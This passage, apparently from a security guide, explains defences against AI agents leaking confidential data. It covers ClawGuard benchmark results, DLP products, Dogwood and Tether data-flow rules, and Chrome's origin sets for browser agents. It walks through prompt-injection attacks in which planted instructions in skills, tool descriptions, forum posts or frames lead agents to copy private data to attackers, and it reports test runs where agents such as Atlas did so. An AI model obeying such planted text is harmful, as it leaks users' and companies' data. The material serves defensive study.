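Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models on six attack benchmarks. In three of these, the attacks arrived in web pages, documents or similar content, and modern models resisted nearly all of them without help. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions were in a tool's description or in a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that extends an agent. The table gives the average attack success across the five models, calculated from the published results.

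| Benchmark | Where the instructions were planted | Without ClawGuard (%) | With ClawGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | Skill files | 34.3 | 8.3 |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 37.9 | 10.5 |
| MCPSecurityBench | Tool descriptions and responses | 23.4 | 5.4 |

ClawGuard also has a separate language-model judge that inspects each skill before its first use, so some of the improvement on SkillInject may come from the judge rather than the rules. Six attacks on that benchmark still succeeded against GPT-5.4 with ClawGuard. They changed the content of the agent's work, for example by biasing a review, and needed no forbidden tool call.

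Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work using other benchmarks with web, operating-system and programming tasks. When the software refused every call that needed approval, the agents completed 87.4 per cent as many tasks as they did without ClawGuard. With up to three approvals per task, this rose to 95.1 per cent. The figure was lowest for web tasks, at 78.5 per cent without approvals. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 21.6 per cent fewer tasks in that setting and GPT-5.4 completed 8.1 per cent fewer, probably because stronger models write more accurate rules.

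These figures don't show how ClawGuard would perform with a real user. In the attack tests, every request for approval was automatically refused, but the higher completion rate depends on someone accepting up to three requests. A user who accepts requests to get her work done may also accept one caused by an attack.

### Combining company rules with task rules

An administrator knows which partners have signed contracts and which files are confidential, and can test a rule for weeks before enforcing it. Rules that a model drafts for a single request can be based on what the user has just asked for, but there is no time to test them, and the user may only look at them briefly. ClawGuard and ActGov combine administrator-written and model-drafted rules, and sharing rules can be combined in the same way.

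Let T be the people with whom the user asked the agent to share the file. The policy engine allows the call without asking only if

N ⊆ S ∩ T

If the employee asks the agent to share the price file with Nina, then T = {Nina} and the call can run. If she asks only for a summary of her mail, T is empty, so planted instructions cannot make the agent share the file, even with Nina. If she asks the agent to share it with an unknown outsider, that person is in T but not in S, so the company's rule still prevents the leak.

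A mistake in T can't give access to anyone outside S, so the company can let a model draft T. A mistake in S has worse consequences, because it can let through an employee's request that the company should have refused. An administrator should therefore maintain S, and the agent should have no tool that can change it.

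## Uploading files: content inspection and file history

A rule that compares reader sets can also control uploads if someone has recorded who may read the file. That record is often missing because agents keep creating new files. If the wholesaler's agent copies or summarizes the price file, the new file may have no reader list.

A company can close this gap by inspecting the file's contents for signs of confidential data, as data loss prevention (DLP) products do, or by recording where the contents came from and applying the sources' restrictions to the new file.

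### How DLP products recognise a confidential file

A classification label is a mark such as "Confidential" that a person or program attaches to a file. Many products store the label inside the file, so it survives copying and renaming. A rule that blocks uploads of labelled files to outside sites is easy to write, but it has no effect on unlabelled files.

Pattern matching searches the text for data with a recognisable form. A payment card number has a limited range of lengths and ends in a check digit, so software can rule out most other numbers. Prices are much harder to recognise, since "14.20" could also be a time of day or a section number.

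Fingerprinting compares a file with known confidential files. The simplest fingerprint is a hash, a short value calculated from all the file's bytes. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, but changing one cell of a spreadsheet changes the hash. To find partial copies, software can hash short, overlapping passages and count how many also occur in the confidential original. This finds three pages pasted into a longer report, but not a summary in different words.

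All of these methods work less well once data changes form, and agents often summarise and reformat it. According to Netskope's *Cybersecurity Insiders 2026 Unified Data Security Report* (2026), only 9 per cent of organisations can reliably recognise sensitive data after someone has modified it. Netskope sells data protection products, so it has an interest in a low figure.

### Where DLP products intercept an upload

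DLP products monitor networks, devices and cloud services, as IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* explains. A managed browser, one whose settings the company controls, is a fourth place to monitor data. It can inspect files and also text that someone pastes into a web page, which discloses data without a file.

| Position | What the software can inspect | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
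| Company network | The destination of each connection, and the contents if the company decrypts the traffic | Agents that run outside the network |
| Device | Files that local programs open, and the clipboard | Agents that run in a provider's cloud |
| Managed browser | The chosen file, the pasted text, the page and often the signed-in account | Scripts and tools that contact a service directly |
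| Cloud service | Files in that service and their sharing settings | Files that go to other services |

When an employee leaks a file, it usually passes through at least one of these positions. Andrew Bales, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that people used to download information and then share it with an outsider, whereas an agent can connect to the data source through an interface such as MCP. A file can then move from the document store to another service without reaching the employee's laptop.

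Vendors have started adding checks inside the agent's own software. Netskope's *Policy on Paper, Risk in Practice* describes an integration with Claude Enterprise that inspects prompts and tool-call data before they reach the model. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* covers a product that attaches to coding agents, tool gateways and agent runtimes. The product infers the purpose of the user's request and checks the agent's actions against that purpose and company policy. The announcement contains no test results. A language model probably makes the inference, in which case the product has the same weakness as other model judges.

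### Which Microsoft Purview rules apply to an agent

Purview is Microsoft's family of data protection products, including DLP and sensitivity labels. Each DLP policy's scope specifies whose actions it covers. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* warns that a policy covering only users and groups silently excludes agent instances, which are agents that an administrator manages much like user accounts. The administrator has to add each instance, or a security group containing it, to the scope. Otherwise, a rule that stops the wholesaler's employee from uploading the price file may not stop her agent.

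Adding an agent to the scope helps only if Purview supports that type of agent. According to Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types*, Microsoft 365 Copilot agents have full coverage, including DLP and sensitivity labels, but some other types get only data classification. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* lists DLP support for agents built in Copilot Studio.

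| Purview control | What happens when an agent acts |
|---|---|
| DLP policy for users and groups | Excludes agent instances until an administrator adds them |
| Access to a file in Agent 365 | Somebody has to share the file explicitly with the agent instance |
| Label that encrypts a file | The encryption must explicitly give the agent instance the rights to view and extract; a grant to all users is not enough |
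| Label on a source document | Content that Agent 365 newly creates does not inherit it |
| DLP for prompts in Microsoft Foundry | Can block sensitive data in prompts to apps and agents built there |

The missing label inheritance is the most serious of these for uploads. Microsoft claims on its Tech Community site that its information protection helps ensure that agents "inherit and honor" sensitivity labels. But its documentation for Agent 365, its system for managing agents, says that new content is neither labelled nor encrypted automatically. An agent could therefore summarise a confidential spreadsheet in an unlabelled document, and a rule that relies on labels would allow that document to be uploaded.

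The Foundry control, which Microsoft's *MC1304291* (2026) announced in May, applies to data sent to the model. An agent can copy and upload a file without its contents entering a prompt. A prompt check can't stop that upload, so the company must also check uploads directly.

### Agents in Chrome and Edge

Berschadski (2026), who directs product management for Chrome Enterprise at Google, writes in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome Enterprise Premium lets a company enforce DLP on an agent's behaviour in the same way as on a person's risky actions. He says that if an employee has no permission to access or export some data, her agent has none either. He does not describe separate rules for uploads, pastes and downloads. Chrome's own agent also stops for a person's approval before steps such as submitting a financial transaction or sending a mass email, but his examples don't include uploading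 a file.

An administrator can check the coverage with a file that contains a made-up card number. She uploads the file and pastes its text as an ordinary employee, then has the agent do both. She should repeat the test in every browser the company uses, including Edge, and with every kind of agent that controls those browsers, since a browser may handle its built-in agent differently from an outside program that simulates clicks. The result may also depend on whether the agent acts under the employee's account or its own identity, because Purview's policies are scoped by identity.

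Many companies would struggle to apply a special rule to agents because their records do not distinguish agents from people. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which 53 per cent of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens. Forty per cent of organisations had been unable to reconstruct what an agent did, and 70 per cent could not map how sensitive data moved across their AI systems.

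### How often DLP blocks a leak

The most quoted recent figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance survey *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), released on 9 October. Among respondents who had experienced a data loss, 16 per cent said DLP blocked their most significant incident before any data left. IT Brew describes this as 16 per cent of "reported detections", which would be a different measure. Respondents answered about only one incident each, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all attempted leaks that DLP stopped.

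*Most DLP tools catch data loss only after exfiltration* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a sample of 433 IT and security professionals, mainly in the United States and Canada. Of their organisations, 73 per cent had confirmed at least one data loss in the previous 24 months. If all the respondents from those organisations answered the question, the 16 per cent represents about 50 people.

The figure probably makes DLP look worse than it is. A leak that DLP stops immediately does little harm, so people are less likely to remember it as their most significant incident. The survey's sponsor and partner, Jazz, sells a competing kind of DLP and advertises it by claiming that rule-based DLP is broken. The question was also about data losses in general, not specifically those caused by agents.

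The survey's results on enforcement are more useful for planning upload rules:

| Channel | Respondents who named it as a leading risk (%) | Organisations that strictly block it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI tools | 48 | 22 |
| Cloud storage uploads | 41 | 19 |
| Removable media | 10 | 31 |

Cloud uploads are part of everyday work, so blocking them causes complaints. Of the survey respondents, 71 per cent had met resistance to DLP enforcement within their company, and 54 per cent had softened it in some way. The same proportion said most of the alerts they handled were false. A method that guesses from a file's contents has to raise fewer false alarms, or people will turn it off.

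### A rule based on earlier tool calls

Rules based on a file's history can control uploads without guessing what the file contains. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar, the policy language in AgentCore Policy, so that rules can depend on an agent's past actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives examples of rules that need this, including one that forbids an agent from contacting outsiders after it has accessed confidential data.

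The following Dogwood rule forbids uploading a copy of the price file. It adapts an example from *Tether*, by Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), who built a competing system at Google DeepMind.

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"UploadFile", resource)
when temporal {
  !Action::"WriteFile"::response{ input.path: context.input.path }
  since within 24h
  Action::"CopyFile"::request{
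    input.src: "prices.xlsx",
    input.dst: context.input.path
  }
};
```

The rule applies if the agent copied `prices.xlsx` to the path it is uploading from within the last 24 hours and has not written to that path since. The exception for later writes makes sense if `WriteFile` replaces the whole file. If the tool can change a single cell, the agent could alter one price and then upload all the others. An agent that has already read the prices could also write the same ones back to the file.

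The rule matches the request to copy rather than the response to a completed copy, which matters because agents often make several calls at once. In AWS's example, transfers have a total limit of $5,000, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three. The third is refused if the rule adds up requests instead.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the longest time window in AgentCore is 24 hours, and a rule covers only events from the same session, identified by an ID that the software calling the gateway supplies. A rule therefore misses a file copied in one session and uploaded in another. Cedar's formal analysis tools also don't work on these time-based conditions.

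### Why typed file tools make this easier

A typed file tool has separate, named arguments, such as `copy_file(source, destination)`, so the rule above can compare the destination of an old copy with the path of the current upload. If the agent works through a shell, each action is one line of text that may start any program. Sistla and colleagues point out that Dogwood can match a past command only by its exact text or by a wildcard for the whole field, so it cannot extract a file name from the command. The rule's author would have to write out the exact copy command in advance, and any other command or short script that copied the file would not match.

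AWS has narrowed this gap with Strands Box, a sandbox whose built-in shell records which files each command reads and writes. The shell doesn't record what other programs, such as an archiving tool, read or write. An upload's record includes the receiving host but not the file, so anyone writing a rule has to assume that the agent uploaded whatever the command had just read.

Even with typed tools, an event log doesn't attach anything to the file itself. If the agent copies the price file twice, the rule finds no direct copy from `prices.xlsx` to the final path. The author needs a second rule for two steps and a third rule for three. With m tools that can copy a file and chains of up to k steps, the number of patterns is

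m + m² + … + mᵏ

Two such tools, one for copying and one for renaming, produce 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 patterns for chains of up to three steps. A third tool raises the total to 39. AgentCore allows only 25 temporal policies per policy engine and three temporal operators in each policy.

One broad rule can replace all the patterns by forbidding the agent to upload any file written after it read the price file. But this rule would also block a public brochure that the agent copied afterwards.

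### Labels that follow a file

Tether avoids the list of patterns by giving each file a label and updating it whenever data moves. It works with agents that run arbitrary shell commands, and it decides what a command does by running it in isolation:

1. Tether runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system. The program can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer. A local proxy holds back network requests.
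2. Tether records the program's system calls, the requests by which a program asks the operating system to open a file or make a connection.
3. It translates them into a sequence of 11 kinds of action, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`.
4. The policy engine checks each action against the rules and the current labels.
5. If every action passes, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

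Each rule in Tether's language specifies a kind of action, a condition, and the answers to give when the condition holds and when it fails. Conditions can compare labels or test whether a path or host is on a list. The policy used in the tests has four confidentiality levels, which are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret in increasing order. A second label records integrity, as in FIDES.

Let σ(f) be the label of file f, and let T be the label of everything the agent has read into its context. Leaving aside an extra label for folders, Tether updates the labels like this:

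| Action | Update |
|---|---|
| Read f into the context | T becomes T ⊔ σ(f) |
| Copy f to g | σ(g) becomes σ(f) |
| Combine f and g into h | σ(h) becomes σ(f) ⊔ σ(g) |
| Write from the context into f | σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T |

An upload of f to an ordinary outside host may proceed only if the confidentiality part of the combined label is low enough:

T ⊔ σ(f) ⊑ Internal

One rule of this form covers a chain of copies of any length because each copy passes its label to the next. Unlike the Dogwood example, Tether makes no exception for a rewritten file. Writing from the context can raise a file's label but never lower it.

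The rule includes T because the agent may put anything it has read into a request. This causes the same label creep as in FIDES. Once the agent has read a Sensitive file, it can't upload even a public brochure to an ordinary outside host. Copying a Sensitive file without displaying it leaves T unchanged, so the agent can still upload unrelated files.

Tether also tracks programs conservatively. If a program reads file a and later writes file b, Tether assumes that data moved from a to b, because system calls do not show what the program did with the data in between.

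### What Tether proves and what it assumes

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs about programs. They proved that adding a permissive rule cannot override an existing rule's refusal, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged.

They also proved seven properties of the policy used in their tests. One is that Secret data never leaves the local network, and that Sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services. The proof covers sequences of any length. A language model drafts each proof, but Lean accepts it only if every step is valid, so the proof's validity doesn't depend on the model's reliability.

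The proofs assume that the actions were translated correctly. If Tether fails to record one way of copying a file, the copy gets the wrong label despite the proofs. To look for such errors, the team generated random chains of file operations and checked that Tether reached the expected decision. They also had a language model try to break the rules in ten tasks. Early versions failed in up to 40 per cent of attempts, partly because Tether did not track hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of fixes, no attempt succeeded.

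### Attacks blocked and work interrupted

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks of programming and system administration work, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. For comparison, they tested Claude Code's language-model check, Auto Mode, on the same runs, both with its default rules and with Tether's policy as written instructions.

| Check | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
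|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Tether's lead was much smaller on LinuxArena, where Auto Mode with Tether's policy blocked 143 of 145 attacks. It also blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether did, at 1.7 per cent compared with 5.0 per cent.

The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could model every action. The main test excluded runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block or refer to a person but can't yet track in detail. It also excluded attacks that no data-flow rule can detect, such as harmful code in a file the agent was allowed to change. Among the replayable runs outside the main test, 28.2 per cent in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent in LinuxArena would have required a judgement about content.

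The false alarm rate is probably somewhat too low, because the team refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too much harmless work. A company's first policy won't have been refined this way. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes to protected system files and 7 involved hosts that the task had not declared. In the other 17, the agent had read confidential files, for example by searching the whole disk for a word.

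Blocking 4.7 per cent of harmless runs is a lot when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each attack it stopped. Some of these refusals would be justified because the task had not asked for the change, but a reviewer would still have to look at them. The Cloud Security Alliance survey gives an idea of what happens to controls that mostly produce false alarms.

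Sistla and colleagues don't give a figure for the delay, but they say that strace, the program they used to record system calls, added significant overhead and slowed their experiments. They suggest replacing it with a faster method. A company would need to measure the delay with its own commands, since a program that opens thousands of files makes far more system calls than one that sends a single request.

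### One spreadsheet in four steps

The following example is constructed. The wholesaler has labelled `prices.xlsx` as confidential, which corresponds to Sensitive in Tether. The agent does four things:

1. It copies `prices.xlsx` to `draft.xlsx`.
2. It renames `draft.xlsx` to `notes.xlsx`.
3. It reads `notes.xlsx` and writes `summary.txt`, which says that the three largest customers will pay about 6 per cent more next quarter.
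4. It uploads `summary.txt` to an outside storage service.

The table shows whether each method would stop this upload, and whether it would have stopped the agent from uploading `notes.xlsx` instead.

| Method | Upload of `notes.xlsx` | Upload of `summary.txt` |
|---|---|---|
| Classification label | Stopped, if the label is stored in the file | Missed, if new content gets no label |
| Pattern matching | Stopped only if the sheet contains something distinctive, such as customer numbers | Missed |
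| Hash of the whole file | Stopped | Missed |
| Hashes of passages | Stopped | Missed |
| Dogwood rule for one copy | Missed, because the path has changed | Missed |
| Broad Dogwood rule | Stopped, if the log counts renaming as writing | Stopped, along with unrelated files |
| Tether | Stopped | Stopped |

Tether treats renaming as copying and then deleting the original, so `notes.xlsx` is still Sensitive after the second step. When the agent reads it, T becomes Sensitive. Provided the policy lets the agent write in its working folder, the summary gets the label

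σ(summary.txt) = Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive

Sensitive ranks above Internal, so Tether refuses the upload. It would also refuse a summary that said only that the price list was ready for review, whereas most content inspection would let that harmless sentence through.

File history fails when the starting label is wrong. Suppose a price list was saved before the company installed Tether, and nobody labelled it. Tether labels it Public by default, so the agent can upload it. Content inspection might have identified it as a price list from a fingerprint or a pattern. A company can therefore use content inspection to suggest labels for existing files, and file history to carry those labels over to files the agent makes from them. The company also needs a way for the sales manager to lower a label when she decides to publish the prices. The tested policy has no such action, although Sistla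 and colleagues say it would be easy to add.

### Whose account receives the file

The upload rules so far identify the destination by its host name, such as `api.github.com`. This isn't enough for a cloud service, where thousands of companies and private users keep files at the same address in separate accounts. A company's own area in such a service is often called a tenant. If the wholesaler allows its storage provider's domain, the agent can upload the price file to the company's tenant, but it may also be able to upload it to an outsider's account with the same provider. EchoLeak exploited a similar gap in a list of approved domains.

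Tether's tested policy identifies network destinations by host name and IP address, so if a task requires GitHub, the agent may send Internal files to any repository there that accepts them. Sensitive files are safer because the policy blocks the agent from sending them to ordinary outside hosts.

Some services include the account in the web address. A sample policy by Sistla and colleagues for OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, specifies a host, a method and a path. It permits every path, but a company could limit uploads to paths that begin with its own organisation's name. If the address doesn't reveal the account, the browser may still have that information, or a proxy that decrypts the traffic can look for it in the request. Tether's prototype decrypts encrypted web traffic only for the simulated services in its tests. Netskope advertises visibility into both managed instances of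 AI services (the customer's own accounts) and unmanaged ones (other accounts), and applies policies that depend on the destination.

The policy engine has to identify who owns the destination of an upload, because it may not belong to the account the agent is signed in to. Many storage services let users create a link that other people can use to add files to the user's folder. If the agent follows an outsider's link, the file goes to the outsider's folder, even though the agent may still be signed in as the wholesaler's employee.

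The company's own tenant can contain folders that contractors or the whole workforce can open, so the reader check from the sharing rules still applies. Let A be the set of approved tenants, R(d) the people who can open destination folder d, and S(f) the people who may read file f. The policy engine allows the upload only if

owner(d) ∈ A and R(d) ⊆ S(f)

For a new file such as `summary.txt`, S(f) has to come from the file's history. Tether's four levels can't provide S(f) because they don't specify individual readers, and neither do Agent Framework's three. Sistla and colleagues designed the language to work with other sets of labels, so a company could use reader lists like those in FIDES, but their tests did not include reader lists.

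## Moving data between websites: browser agents and Chrome's origin limits

An agent in a browser can move a file's contents without uploading the file. It can read prices on one site and type them into a text box on another, where the site's operator and perhaps every visitor can read them. Browser developers have spent about 30 years building up the same-origin policy to stop web pages from moving data this way. An agent can bypass the policy because it reads and types much as the user does.

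### What the same-origin policy prevents

An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port by which a browser separates one site from another. The scheme is the protocol, such as http or https, and the port is a number that identifies one service on a server. For a page w, the origin is

o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))

When a script on page k requests data that belongs to page s, the browser allows it only if o(k) = o(s). Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, compare several pages with one whose scheme is http, whose host is `www.example.com` and whose port is 80:

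| Scheme | Host | Port | Same origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| http | `www.example.com` (another page) | 80 | Yes |
| https | `www.example.com` | 443 | No |
| http | `example.com` | 80 | No |
| http | `www.example.com` | 8080 | No |

The policy lets an employee safely open an unknown shop in one tab and her bank in another, because the shop's scripts cannot read her balance. It also applies within a single page that contains frames, which are areas that display another page, such as an advert. If a frame and the page around it have different origins, neither can read the other.

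The policy does not stop the employee from copying her balance and pasting it into the shop's contact form, because she knows what she is moving and where it is going. Wang and colleagues therefore count a transfer by an agent as a violation only if the user did not authorise it.

### How an agent gets around the policy

Suppose the wholesaler's employee asks her agent to look up an order and then answer a question on a public forum:

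1. The agent opens the order system, and its software puts the contents of the page into the prompt.
2. The agent opens the forum. The order is still in the prompt.
3. A forum post contains planted instructions. The model follows them and responds with a tool call that types the customer's prices into the reply box.
4. The agent submits the reply, and the forum publishes it.

The same-origin policy doesn't block this attack because no script on the forum requests data from the order system. Instead, the planted text gets the agent to access the data, which the browser would have prevented a malicious script on the forum from doing.

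In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents. The company's *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working attacks that stole data or confused one login session with another. It names no products because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure.

### Seven browsers tested with facts about Alice

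For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven browser agents in late January and early February 2026, including ChatGPT Atlas with and without its Agent Mode.

The researchers built simple pages about a fictional Alice. The main page said she liked cats, a frame inside it said she liked horses, and a page in another tab said she liked koalas. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. They used other pages to test whether the agent would type text when the user asked, and whether it would follow typing instructions on the page.

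| Browser agent | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types at the user's request | Followed the page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
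| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission to switch mode | With permission |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" means the agent did it at least once. A "no" is weaker evidence because it rests on a limited number of failures. After an agent first failed, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried at least three more times in new chats. The software may have made the action impossible, or the model may only have declined. Firefox's limits are clearly in the software, because it sends the model only the main page's text, and only after the user clicks a button. Atlas's ordinary mode sometimes included text from frames in its summaries in early trials, but later stopped. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect this restriction comes from the model's training or instructions,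 which planted text might overcome.

### The theft on Atlas and the preconditions elsewhere

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the theft itself only on Atlas in Agent Mode. The user asked for a summary of a page that contained a frame from another origin. Following planted instructions, the agent included the frame's text in its summary and typed the summary into a form on the main page. The form automatically sent the summary to the attacker's server. A malicious frame also succeeded in taking text from the page around it.

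Roesner and Kohlbrenner used their own pages, harmless data and simplified planted instructions. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The demonstration shows that once the model followed the instructions, no other control in Atlas stopped the transfer. It does not show how often a disguised attack would succeed against a real user.

The study showed that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could read a frame from another origin and type into a page. The theft requires only these two abilities and a successful injection. The study did not demonstrate the theft itself on these agents, because they refused the simple test instructions and the researchers did not try to develop better ones. Protection against it therefore depended on how well each model resisted planted text.

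A malicious page that displays a bank's website in a frame would often get nothing useful, because many sensitive sites refuse to appear in frames and browsers may withhold the cookies that would show the user as logged in. These protections don't help when the malicious content is itself in the frame, such as an advert on a page where the employee is logged in. The advert could use the agent to read that page, and the company may have no control over which adverts appear there.

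An attacker can also use the agent to act on another site, for example by filling in and submitting a form. Claude for Chrome carries an additional risk because it can run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. In a demonstration, instructions in a frame led it to change the text of the surrounding page. The user had to confirm first, so this too was not a complete attack.

Data can also cross between sites through an agent's memory of earlier chats. Near the end of the experiments, Comet correctly listed animals from several pages it had read earlier. If one of those pages had impersonated the user's bank, the agent might later have given her the impostor's phone number. This would not require planted instructions, because the agent would only be repeating a false fact without tracking which site it came from. If the software recorded the source of each remembered fact, it could leave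 out facts from other origins, or at least show the user where they came from.

### Vendor replies and later tests

According to the paper, Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the researchers' report, OpenAI declined it, and Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied. According to a later University of Washington news release, Perplexity had also declined it, and there was no clear way to fix the problems while keeping the browsers' capabilities. Neither the release nor the researchers' project page, last updated on 15 April, mentions a fix in any of the products. Gifts from Microsoft, whose browser was among the seven, partly funded the study.

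Later tests suggest the underlying problem remained. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark in which an agent first uses a page containing private data and then visits a page where an attacker has planted instructions. The private pages imitate ten kinds of site, such as banks, mailboxes and staff portals. The second page imitates X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

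Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, or 66 per cent, according to a count of the published results. Comet leaked it in 61 to 67 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Each pair of sites had only three runs, so differences between individual pairs mean little. But across all ten kinds of private data, Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms and in 12 of 30 on GitHub. One likely reason is that the attacker can control a whole form, including what its questions ask for, but only part of a GitHub page.

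The agent in these tests visited two pages in turn, with no frame involved, so the tests did not repeat the University of Washington attack on Atlas. For the same reason, they can't show whether OpenAI has changed how Atlas handles frames. They also did not cover Chrome or Claude for Chrome.

Wang and colleagues also tested for leaks without an attacker, using BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent. They asked the agent to summarise a page containing a frame from another origin and to write the summary into the page. The agent copied private data from the frame in every run. When it visited the two origins' pages separately, they observed no leaks.

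### Chrome's two sets of origins

Applying the same-origin policy to agents unchanged would make them far less useful. Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. His December 2025 post describes a design that permits some transfers between sites and blocks the rest. Chrome keeps two lists for each session, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets:

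- On a read-only origin, the agent may read pages but not click or type.
- On a read-writable origin, it may also click and type.

The model may receive content only from origins on one of the two lists. If a page contains a frame from any other origin, the browser leaves the frame out of what it sends to the model, even though the user still sees it. This would have prevented the accidental leaks in BrowserOS if the frame's origin was on neither list. It would also keep instructions planted in an unrelated advert out of the prompt.

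A gating function decides which origins go on the lists. The agent's main model proposes an origin, and the function checks whether it is relevant to the user's task. The function does not receive page content, so text planted on a page cannot reach it directly. Chrome runs the check before the agent opens a new site and again if a page redirects the browser to a new origin. The main model may use pages that the user has shared with it, but it cannot add an origin without the function's approval. Tools that do not use web pages get a similar check, which treats read and write calls separately.

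Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google does not explain how Chrome determines relevance or how well the decision withstands malicious input. The main model reads page content, so an attacker may be able to influence what it proposes. A relevant site can also be untrustworthy. If an employee asks for quotes from new suppliers, a dishonest supplier's site is relevant to her task, and the agent may have to type into its order form.

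### Three sites and two permitted transfers

In the forum example, suppose the employee also wants the agent to check a carrier's tracking page, so that it can tell a customer when an order will arrive. The order system and the carrier's site are read-only, and the forum is writable. This table is constructed from the rules in Parker's post:

| From | To the order system | To the carrier | To the forum |
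|---|---|---|---|
| Order system | Same site | Blocked | Allowed |
| Carrier | Blocked | Same site | Allowed |
| Forum | Blocked | Blocked | Same site |

The design permits two transfers between sites. If all three sites were writable, it would permit six. In general, if the agent can read n sites and write to w of them, the number of permitted transfers is

w(n − 1)

The number of possible transfers between sites grows quickly when an agent can write to every site. With ten sites, there are 90 possible transfers, compared with 9 if the agent can write to only one.

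Blocking the other four transfers also protects the order system from unwanted changes. Someone who plants instructions on the forum can't make the agent cancel an order, because the agent isn't allowed to click or type in the order system. When the target is a read-only site, the restriction would block the forged actions that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe.

However, many sites are hard to use without clicking or typing. If the carrier displays a delivery date only after the agent enters a tracking number, its site has to be writable, and the number of permitted transfers doubles to four. The order system's prices could then end up in the carrier's search box. An agent could avoid this by opening the tracking page at an address that includes the number, but Chrome also limits model-generated addresses to known, public ones.

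### When the writable site publishes what the agent types

Both permitted transfers end at the forum, which everyone can read. The agent needs some data from the order system to answer the customer, but the order page also shows the customer's negotiated prices. If the agent includes those prices in its answer, whether by mistake or because of planted instructions, the origin sets allow the transfer.

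An origin identifies a site but doesn't show who can read a particular page on it. The reader check from the rules for messages would block the prices, because some of the forum's readers aren't allowed to see them. The delivery date alone could pass if the company treated it as public, but software that labels replies as cautiously as FIDES would first have to separate the date from the prices. A managed browser's rules for pasted text might recognise the prices, but only if they had a distinctive format.

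Origins also cannot distinguish between accounts or documents on one site, a weakness they share with host names in upload rules. If a document service keeps the confidential price list and a public brochure at the same host, the agent can copy from the list into the brochure without crossing an origin.

### What the User Alignment Critic gains and misses

The origin sets restrict where the agent may act. Within those limits, Google's User Alignment Critic, a separate model built on Gemini, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. If it rejects an action, the main model receives feedback and can change its plan. After repeated rejections, the main model can return control to the user.

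The critic receives only facts about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to model judges because planted text can manipulate a judge just as it can manipulate the agent. Keeping web content from the critic answers part of that objection. Text on the forum can still influence the main model, which proposes the action, so the description that reaches the critic may be misleading. Parker's claim is therefore limited to direct manipulation from the web.

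The critic should be good at rejecting actions unrelated to the task. If instructions on the forum told the agent to change the employee's delivery address in an online shop, the critic could reject the action without reading the forum, because the employee had asked only for an answer to a customer.

It is harder for the critic to catch an action that fits the task but has the wrong content. The employee asked the agent to post an answer on the forum. If the critic receives only the fact that the agent is about to type into the reply box, it has no basis for blocking an answer that contains prices. If it also receives the text, it might detect the prices, but it would still have to identify them as confidential to this customer and the forum as public. Parker does not list which facts the critic receives, so it is unclear how many such leaks it could catch.

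Missing context can also lead the critic to block legitimate work. Suppose the forum requires new members to accept its rules before they post. The page explains this, but the critic sees only a click on an unexpected button. A critic that could read the page would probably allow the click, but an attacker could then disguise a harmful button with a similar explanation. For an agent that can read company data, hiding the page from the critic seems better, since a wrongly blocked click usually does less harm than a leak.

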